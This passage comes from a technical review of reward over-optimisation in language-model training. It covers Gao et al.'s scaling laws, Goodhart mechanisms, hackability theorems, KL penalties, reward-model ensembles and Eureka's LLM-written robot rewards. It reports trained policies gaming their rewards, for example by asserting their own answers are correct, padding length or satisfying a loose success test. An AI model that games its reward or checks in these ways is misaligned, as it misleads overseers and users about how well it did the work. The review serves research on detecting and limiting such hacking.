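| LSC | takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, with a high reference score | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| PAR | takes the sigmoid of the difference from a reference score | 70.8 | 69.4 |
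| WARM | averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| ODIN | separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Reg | penalises extreme scores when training the reward model | 0.0 | 69.4 |

After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), plain PPO answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with a stream of phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics". Clipping did not prevent this kind of collapse, probably because its limits rise with the running mean. When the researchers trained the three best methods for a second epoch, min–max and WARM deteriorated but PAR did not.

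The last column shows that every method, including plain PPO, passed through a checkpoint that won about 70% of comparisons, and PAR's was no better than the rest. PAR's advantage is a longer stretch of training in which it is safe to stop. This helps developers who can't check the policy often, but is of little use to one who already has a good reference reward. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also restrained high rewards and improved the win rate, as did putting a simple ceiling on the score.

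The sigmoid never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. If a reward model scores a flattering wrong answer above a correct one, as all five in the ICML study sometimes did, the wrong answer still scores higher under PAR. Bounding the reward guards against the nonsense found at extreme scores but does not reduce ordinary sycophancy.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results. The abstract claims a win rate at least 5 percentage points above competing methods on AlpacaEval, but PAR's lead over min–max is 3.8 points with the length adjustment and 4.4 without. PAR's final checkpoint also scored 1.4 points above the one selected as its best, which gives some idea of the noise. The theorem that bounded rewards limit the variance of returns assumes a discount factor below 1, while the PPO runs used exactly 1. The variance from the sigmoid part is still limited,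 because a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

When GRPO replaced PPO, training the same model on the same data produced no reward hacking, and PAR made only a slight difference. GRPO already divides by the spread of scores within each group, so mean–std and min–max scaling cancel out. Fu and colleagues attribute the stability to the absence of a value network. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and short runs.

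The experiments used two datasets and a single base model of 2 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the same level of reward, or the same benefit, would appear in a large assistant. DeepSeek-V3 judged the win rates during training, helped pick the best checkpoints and judged the benchmarks. No people rated the outputs, and any bias DeepSeek-V3 shares with the reward model would count as an improvement in the table.

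## Measuring over-optimisation against a known true reward

It is hard to obtain a reference reward accurate enough to reveal over-optimisation. Human labellers often disagree, so a reliable judgement takes many comparisons, and a language model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by treating one reward model's score as the true reward. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised policies against the imitations, and recorded both the imitation's score and the true reward.

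### A reward model in place of the labellers

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model. A policy generated pairs of responses to prompts, the gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score was always labelled as preferred. They kept 10,000 of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a single proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

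Human raters would have cost too much, because fitting a curve requires precise averages at many points in many runs. Neighbouring points differ so little that each average would need many ratings.

The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want, which matters most when labellers reward flattery. All the reward models also use the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share errors that a person would not make. The labels also lack the noise of human labels.

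A riddle in the paper's appendix shows that the gold model can misjudge answers. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, though few people would agree.

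### Two curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. They computed how far this moves the output from the starting policy with the formula

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

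where the logarithm is natural. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.0.

KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so they plotted everything against its square root, *d*. Writing *R* for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

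The coefficient α sets how much gold reward the policy gains as it first moves away from its starting point, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as it moves further. Each method has its own values of α and β.

Both peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak lies at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, which is four times the KL, the whole gain has gone. For RL the slope is α − β log *d* − β. It reaches zero when log *d* = α/β − 1, so

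$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

To illustrate with invented coefficients, if α is 1 and β is 0.5 for RL, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when *d* = e, or 2.72, which is a KL of 7.4. It falls to 0.98 at *d* = 5. At *d* = 7.39, a KL of about 55, the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The RL formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't hold at the very start of training. Unfortunately, they did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is the curve a developer can see.

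### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, a policy can undergo more optimisation before its gold reward starts to fall. In the RL runs, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly with proxy size. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to a KL of 20.

More data also helps, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than guessing, which has a loss of 0.693 on the comparison task. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, and those trained on 8,000 had a loss of 0.655. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, so the number of different comparisons was what mattered. Larger proxies did not need much less data to cross the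 threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention other internal findings that contradict this.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Two sizes from an old model family are weak evidence about today's agents, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold once models can actively manipulate the proxy.

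PPO needed far more KL than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold score and to degrade it, so the same KL corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under different methods. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, and PPO reaches the higher gold peak. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it degrades in a similar way at high KL.

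When Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the KL penalty, the gold score at any given KL stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. The penalty is still useful to a developer who can't see where the gold score peaks, because it limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. The Gemma2-2B experiments found a better win rate with a stronger penalty, which is consistent with this.

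Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. If the developers retrain the reward model *k* times on the policy's latest responses, and α and β stay the same each time, the RL formula predicts an additional gold reward of β*d* log *k* at the same total distance. In the illustration, two rounds instead of one would add 0.94 at *d* = 2.72. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it must fail for large *k*, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the formula does not hold.

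### Noise alone need not make the true score fall

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant sorted its mechanisms into four types, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both averaging zero. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score *c* is

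$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, a response with a proxy score of 2 has a true reward of 1 on average, and one with a score of 4 has a true reward of 2. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, the response that scores 4 has an average true reward of only 1. The expected true reward is always a positive fraction of the proxy score, however small, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true reward. The same holds approximately if the noise is confined to a very narrow range. Both kinds of noise make the proxy overestimate the true reward, but neither can make the gold score fall.

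The measured gold score did fall, so there must have been another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and the β term, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that held in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping. Causal Goodhart arises when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do. The extremal explanation is a plausible reading of the curves, but no experiment in the paper separates the types.

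### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Could a designer choose a proxy for which the true reward never falls? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer with a theorem. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ that the two rank in opposite ways:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where *J* is the expected return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no step that raises one can lower the other. The theorem concerns the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

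A small example shows why the condition is so strict. Let policies A, B and C have true returns of 1, 0.6 and 0, and proxy returns of 1, 0.3 and 0. Both rewards rank them A, B, C, so the proxy looks safe. Now add a policy that chooses at random at the start, following A with probability 0.45 and C otherwise. Its expected return is 0.45 under either reward, which is worse than B under the true reward but better than B under the proxy. A mixture like this exists whenever B's return is a different fraction of the way from C's to A's under the two rewards. The full proof extends the conclusion to policies that can't remember the initial choice and must randomise again in each state.

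Restricting the policies to a finite list helps, but restricting them to those that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't, because that set still contains enough random mixtures. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only one is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room alone above cleaning the other two.

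A language model gives every token a probability, so the theorem applies to its policies. This does not mean that training will go wrong. Many of the misranked pairs contain a policy that no training run would ever reach, and Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that comes from the proxy alone. The researchers conclude that any guarantee has to come from limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

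### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit over-optimisation, and whether it works depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If the rewards of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

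Suppose the proxy reward overrates a response from the starting policy by more than *x* with probability 1/*x*². Errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 2,000 responses, and otherwise writes as before, gains at least 5 points of average proxy reward at a KL of about 0.005. With errors above a million, one response in 200,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL is about 0.00008. If the probability were e⁻ˣ, the same 5 points would need a KL of about 5 in both cases. With the heavy 1/*x*² tail, the policy is practically the starting model with a few hugely overrated responses added, so its true quality hasn't improved.

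Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty then makes the true reward grow without limit, provided that the true reward is unbounded and also light-tailed. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, since a flaw such as a preference for long responses affects both.

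They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token strings with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. So heavy tails probably did not cause the problems seen with models of this kind, and a bounded reward, such as the sigmoid in PAR, rules them out. Moreover, the theorem shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and which policy PPO finds depends on how training proceeds.

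A different measure of distance removes this loophole. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, starts from a proxy that has a correlation *r* with the true reward on the states and actions of the reference policy. It counts a result as hacking only if the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy. The remedy is a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which adds up

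$$\frac{(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$$

over all states and actions, where μ is how often a policy visits each. In the heavy-tailed illustration the KL shrinks from 0.005 to 0.00008, but the χ² divergence is about 25 in both cases, because dividing by μ_ref makes it expensive to turn a very rare output into a merely rare one.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises the penalty's weight as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This factor is 0.44 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 at 0.5, so a weaker proxy keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Maximising the penalised objective raises a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Setting the weight correctly requires knowing *r*, and measuring *r* requires some access to the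 true reward.

### What the number of comparisons allows

How far the policy can usefully move should depend on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling from both quantities. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random fraction *p* of all responses relevant. With a KL budget of *K* and *M* comparisons, no policy can gain more than

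$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice and keeps the smaller bound.

The bound from the KL budget starts with a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards, so on average its choices are worth exactly the mean. An inequality from information theory limits what a move of size *K* can add to this. For every positive number *t*,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

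and the best choice, *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, gives σ√(2*K*).

The bound from the data comes from counting responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the mean. The best possible policy picks the best of those 2*pM* responses, and the largest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)) on average.

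Ignoring constants, the ceiling is the square root of min(*K*, log *M*). Squaring the number of comparisons doubles log *M*, so it raises the data ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million achieves this once, and the next 41% takes a trillion. The formula also implies that a KL budget well above log(*pM*) brings no further gain. This is hard to apply directly because *p* is a stylised quantity with no obvious value for a real set of prompts.

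The theorem describes true reward levelling off rather than falling. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy score of a response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy score and average true reward are then equal for every policy, so optimising the proxy further can't lower the true reward. The falling curves in Gao's experiment would then come from trained networks that extrapolate worse than this ideal proxy.

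To test the dependence on *M*, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses to each. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-*n*, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*.

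But a curve in log *M* explained 99.0%, which is practically the same. √(log *M*) and log *M* are nearly proportional over this range, and each fit has only ten points. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fits explained only 94.7% to 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% reported in the abstract, and log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The results are strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

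Besides best-of-*n*, the test used policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses in proportion to the exponential of their proxy scores. This approximates the best possible policy under a KL penalty, but it can't produce responses outside those samples. PPO can produce new responses, but the test didn't include a PPO run. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

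### Ensembles of reward models

A natural response to over-optimisation is to train several reward models and discount responses on which their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a copy of Gao's set-up with open models, a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. The five proxies started from the same pre-trained network and were trained on the same comparisons, but each had a different data order and a different random output layer. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

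They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four proxies score one response 2 and the fifth scores it 7, while all five score another response 2.5. The first response scores higher by the mean (3 against 2.5) but lower by the minimum (2 against 2.5). Its scores have a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5, which worked best in the best-of-*n* runs, the third method also scores it lower (1 against 2.5).

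With best-of-*n* and noisy labels, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 75% higher than the average single proxy. Using the mean of the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum or penalising variance did not. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without visibly reducing performance. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

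Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with comparisons made by people. They pre-trained five networks at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

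Ensembles of reward models from different pre-training runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When they were used for best-of-*n* selection on summaries of Reddit posts, the selected summaries beat the supervised model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single reward models. Policies trained against them with PPO were also the least likely to over-optimise. These results are based on scores from a larger reward model trained on the same human data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model, showed more reward hacking in the PPO runs than those scores did.

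Some faults survived because every member of the ensemble had them. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the human-rated answers contained lists, but about half of the outputs did after PPO on the ensemble's reward. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble disagree usefully about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. That would also explain why Coste and colleagues got better results, since their ensembles probably had more random error to average out, particularly in the runs with flipped labels.

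Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), one approach gives a shared network several output layers, while another, which protected better against hacking, trains a small set of extra weights (LoRA) for each member. Neither gives the members separate pre-training, the source of diversity that helped most in Google's experiments. Averaging the weights of several reward models, as WARM does, has the same limitation.

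Members from different developers don't settle the matter either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths problems. The reward was the log-probability that a language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether each answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in long runs while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to assert that it must be right.

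Averaging the verdicts of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the same collapse. This isn't a direct test of Coste's cautious rules, because the models were prompted language models rather than reward models fitted to comparisons, and the experiment did not include taking the minimum of their verdicts. It does show that a policy can find text that models from all four families score too highly.

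Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by putting the correct answer into some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the prompts contained the answer, and fell only slightly when 1% did. The method needs at least some tasks with known answers, and they tested it only on school maths.

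## A language model that writes the reward function: Eureka

When a reward is written as program code, a person can find the line that gives a bad answer a high score, which isn't possible with a reward model's neural network. Robotics researchers usually write rewards as code, in the form of a weighted sum of terms such as the distance to an object or the height of the robot's torso, but the sum is hard to get right. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal.

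Eureka uses GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, for this trial and error. GPT-4 only writes the program that computes the reward. A separate network, the policy, controls a simulated robot and is trained with PPO.

### One round of the search

The developer supplies a short description of the task, the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes, and a fitness function that scores a trained policy. The source code tells GPT-4 which variables exist, such as the positions of the fingertips or the rotation of an object, and leaves out any reward the simulator already has. A round then goes like this:

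1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Each one has to return the total reward and also the value of every term in it.
2. PPO trains one policy on each program that runs without crashing.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the program behind the best one goes forward.
4. A script writes a report on that program's training run, with ten snapshots of every reward term and of the fitness, plus the maximum, mean and minimum of each. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection.
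5. GPT-4 gets the program and the report and writes 16 new versions.

The prompt also explains how to read the report. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole program. If a term hardly changes during training, PPO can't optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If a term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down.

Many first attempts crash, which is one reason Eureka generates 16 programs at a time. Even if three in four programs crashed, all 16 would crash only about 1% of the time.

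A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, generating 400 reward programs for each task. They covered 29 tasks in IsaacGym, NVIDIA's robot simulator. Nine were standard tasks that ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to running on two legs, and 20 involved a pair of robot hands. The searches generated 11,600 programs in total, and nearly every one had its own PPO run. One search took up to a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

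### A running robot with two reward terms

Ma and colleagues print part of a search on the Humanoid task, in which a two-legged robot should run as fast as possible. The fitness is its forward speed. In the second round GPT-4 wrote a reward with two terms, one for forward speed *v* and one for torso height *h*:

$$r = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

The report on its training run included these values:

| Snapshot | 1st | 4th | 6th | 8th | 10th |
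|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 66.72 | 133.44 | 175.90 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Fitness | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 3.67 |

The posture term is flat, and by the end the speed term is more than 60 times as large. A crouch of 30 cm would lower the policy's reward by 0.85 points, and running less than half a centimetre per second faster would offset the loss.

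The exponential also misspecifies the reward in a less obvious way, because it can rank a slower runner above a faster one. Suppose one policy runs at a steady 5 m/s, while another spends half its time at 3 m/s and half at 6. The steady runner covers more ground, but its speed term is e⁵, or about 148, while the other's averages about 212.

If a policy exploited this, the reported speed term would keep climbing while the fitness levelled off. The table shows that pattern, with the speed term rising by 53% and the fitness by 6% between the sixth and tenth snapshots. This alone proves little, because an exponential exaggerates any gain in speed. But a steady run at 3.67 m/s would give a speed term of only about 39. Unless the simulator averages the two figures differently, much of the reported 204 must have come from bursts of speed or from a few unusually fast copies of the robot.

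GPT-4's reply pointed out the flat posture term and proposed a new reward, with a penalty on energetic actions *a*:

$$r = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5}$$

Dividing the speed by 5 puts the two runners in the right order, giving the steady one 2.72 and the other 2.57. Dividing the height by 10 was a mistake. GPT-4 wrote in a code comment that this balances the posture term, but it makes the term even flatter. With the first change alone, a 30 cm crouch would have lowered the reward as much as losing more than 1 m/s of speed. With both changes, it lowers the reward only as much as losing 6 to 8 cm/s.

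The best fitness still rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The search selects programs by their fitness, so GPT-4's explanations don't have to be right. Part of the gain may also be luck, since each program gets only one PPO run.

### The comparison with human-written rewards

The benchmarks come with reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks. According to the abstract of *Eureka*, GPT-4's rewards outperform these on 83% of the tasks. But according to the results section, they matched or beat the human rewards on all 9 standard tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure apparently counts ties as wins.

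The abstract also claims an average normalised improvement of 52%. The score behind it is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

where "Sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function. A reward as good as the human one scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had extreme values. One of GPT-4's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98.

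Training directly on the fitness function usually fails because a robot that never succeeds by chance gets no signal to learn from. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reports average success rates on the two-handed tasks of 10.4% with direct training, 45.9% with the human rewards and 55.3% with Eureka.

Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that had been tuned to the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka had the advantage of picking the best of 400 programs by their fitness. After the first round, its rewards were worse than the human ones on average, and they overtook them only later. The experiment is good evidence that a large search with GPT-4 can beat an expert's reward, but not that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert at the first attempt.

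Feedback improved Eureka's results. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the fitness values alone, the average score on the standard tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 programs at once, with no feedback, gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16 with feedback in between.

### The fitness function decides what counts

Eureka runs one optimisation inside another. PPO trains a policy to maximise a reward, and an outer search selects the reward whose policy has the highest fitness. The search filters out a reward that PPO can exploit, provided the exploit lowers the fitness. Nothing in the loop checks the fitness function, which resembles a reference reward but is also a target because the search selects on it. The choice of what to reward is therefore made in the fitness function instead of the reward program.

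In the two-handed tasks, the fitness function is a test about one line long. The Kettle task is described as pouring water from a kettle into a bucket, but the test counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Starting from the human-written reward, a single round of Eureka raised the success rate, meaning how often the spout ended up near the bucket, from 11% to 91%.

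In one of the door tasks, the benchmark's description and its test appear to contradict each other. According to the description, an open door has to be closed, but the test requires a handle distance of more than 0.5, which presumably means the door is open. GPT-4 reads the description, but the search keeps whichever program passes the test.

Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic report with a person's written comments on how the Humanoid ran. They showed 20 students videos of the resulting robot and the one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, which ran more slowly but more steadily, so speed had been an incomplete measure of good running.

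*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied on such comments from the start. It gives GPT-4 a compact, expert-written summary of the environment in Python-style code. A user watches videos of the trained robot and writes what should change, and GPT-4 revises the reward. Even without comments, the rewards roughly matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Robots also learned six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates of at least 94% as judged by the researchers. With comments, success at stacking cubes rose from zero to nearly 100% in the best case. The revisions don't require a fitness function, but a person has to give feedback after every training run.

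Some later systems automate that person's work. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to review video of the robot and write the comments, and reports an average success rate of 93.7% on four manipulation tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object that Eureka can't define good performance by itself. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, they use a language model to derive the performance measures from a description of the task. This saves work, but if the model misunderstands the task, the error can affect both the reward and the measure meant to reveal it.

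### Fewer training runs and reusable terms

Most of Eureka's computation goes into PPO runs for programs that the search then discards, and some of those programs are near-duplicates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, screen the programs before any training. They give each reward term an uncertainty score:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\text{number of programs with a nearly identical term}}{\text{number of programs}}$$

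A term that appears in 12 of 16 programs gets an uncertainty of 0.25, and one that appears only once gets 0.94. The rationale is that a language model tends to produce the same terms repeatedly for a familiar task, so a rare term is either a mistake or something new. The system drops programs whose terms duplicate another program's. It also sets the weights by Bayesian optimisation instead of having the language model choose them. This method fits a statistical model of how fitness depends on the weights and uses it to choose which weights to try next. Yang and colleagues write that programs with uncertain terms get more of these trials, but their pseudocode divides the number of trials by the uncertainty, which would give those programs fewer.

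Mo tested a very similar method on Eureka's 29 tasks. Its average success rate on the two-handed tasks was 65.6%, about 10 points above Eureka's. The uncertainty scores cut the training iterations needed for a given level of performance by 20%. On the nine standard tasks, the average normalised score was 5.62, compared with 2.66 for Eureka. The higher score is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues capped scores at 3 and Mo, whose average exceeds 3, did not. A gain of 27 points on a single task could account for the whole difference. Mo reports no measure of spread for the averages.

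Another weakness of Eureka is that it rewrites the whole program in every round, so a good term can disappear along with the bad ones around it. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of named terms, which the language model can add to, delete from or revise. The weight of each term depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the term followed the fitness during the last training run. If every new version falls too far below the best result so far, the pool goes back to its previous state.

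Their comparison is better controlled because every method used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 80 or 81 training runs per task. RF-Agent, the third method, explores reward programs with a tree search.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average normalised score, 7 standard tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Average success rate, 10 two-handed tasks | 66.4% | 65.1% | 70.8% |
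| Tasks on which the method had the best mean | 8 | 3 | 6 |

MLREF had the best averages, 25.2% and 6.6% above the next method, but Eureka was best on more individual tasks. On the two-handed tasks, MLREF's lead over Eureka comes entirely from Kettle, where Eureka's success rate was 44% with a standard deviation of 38 points. Without that task, Eureka averages 68.8% and MLREF 68.6%. MLREF did much worse than Eureka at turning an object with one robot hand, the Shadow Hand, but better at the same task with another, the Allegro Hand. The two methods seem to fail on different tasks, and 17 tasks are too few to say which fails less often.

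Liu and colleagues also tested MLREF on three tasks with parts removed. It kept 73% of its performance without the pool, and 53% without the step in which the language model analyses the task and the training results. It kept 41% when GPT-4o, an older model, replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of language model mattered more than any part of the method. The reduced versions often selected rewards that had scored well during the search but did worse in the longer final training. Picking the highest of many noisy fitness scores favours lucky runs, just as best-of-*n* sampling favours outputs that the proxy scores too highly.

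### Tasks the language model may have seen

A language model might do well on these benchmarks because its training data contained the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues consider this unlikely for GPT-4 because its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, around or before the time both benchmarks came out. This argument is weaker for the standard tasks, many of which they acknowledge were already widely used. Their better evidence is that most of GPT-4's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks.

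The researchers also set a new task, in which a simulated robot hand spins a pen. They used a reward from Eureka to train the hand first to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow a spinning pattern. The resulting policy completed many cycles in a row, while a policy trained on the pattern from the start completed none. This shows that the method can work on a new task, but the experiment has no human-written reward for comparison.

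The gains of 2025 and 2026 have not been tested even in this way. Mo and Liu and colleagues used the same public benchmarks as Eureka. Ma and colleagues had promised to publish their prompts and all the generated rewards, so a recent model may have trained on Eureka's own solutions. This could inflate the results of all three methods Liu compared, though it matters less for the comparison between them because they used the same model. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports results comparable to Eureka's on six "unseen" tasks without any rounds of search, but the language model that writes the reward may still be familiar with tasks that are new to the method.

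## A language model that compares game events: Motif

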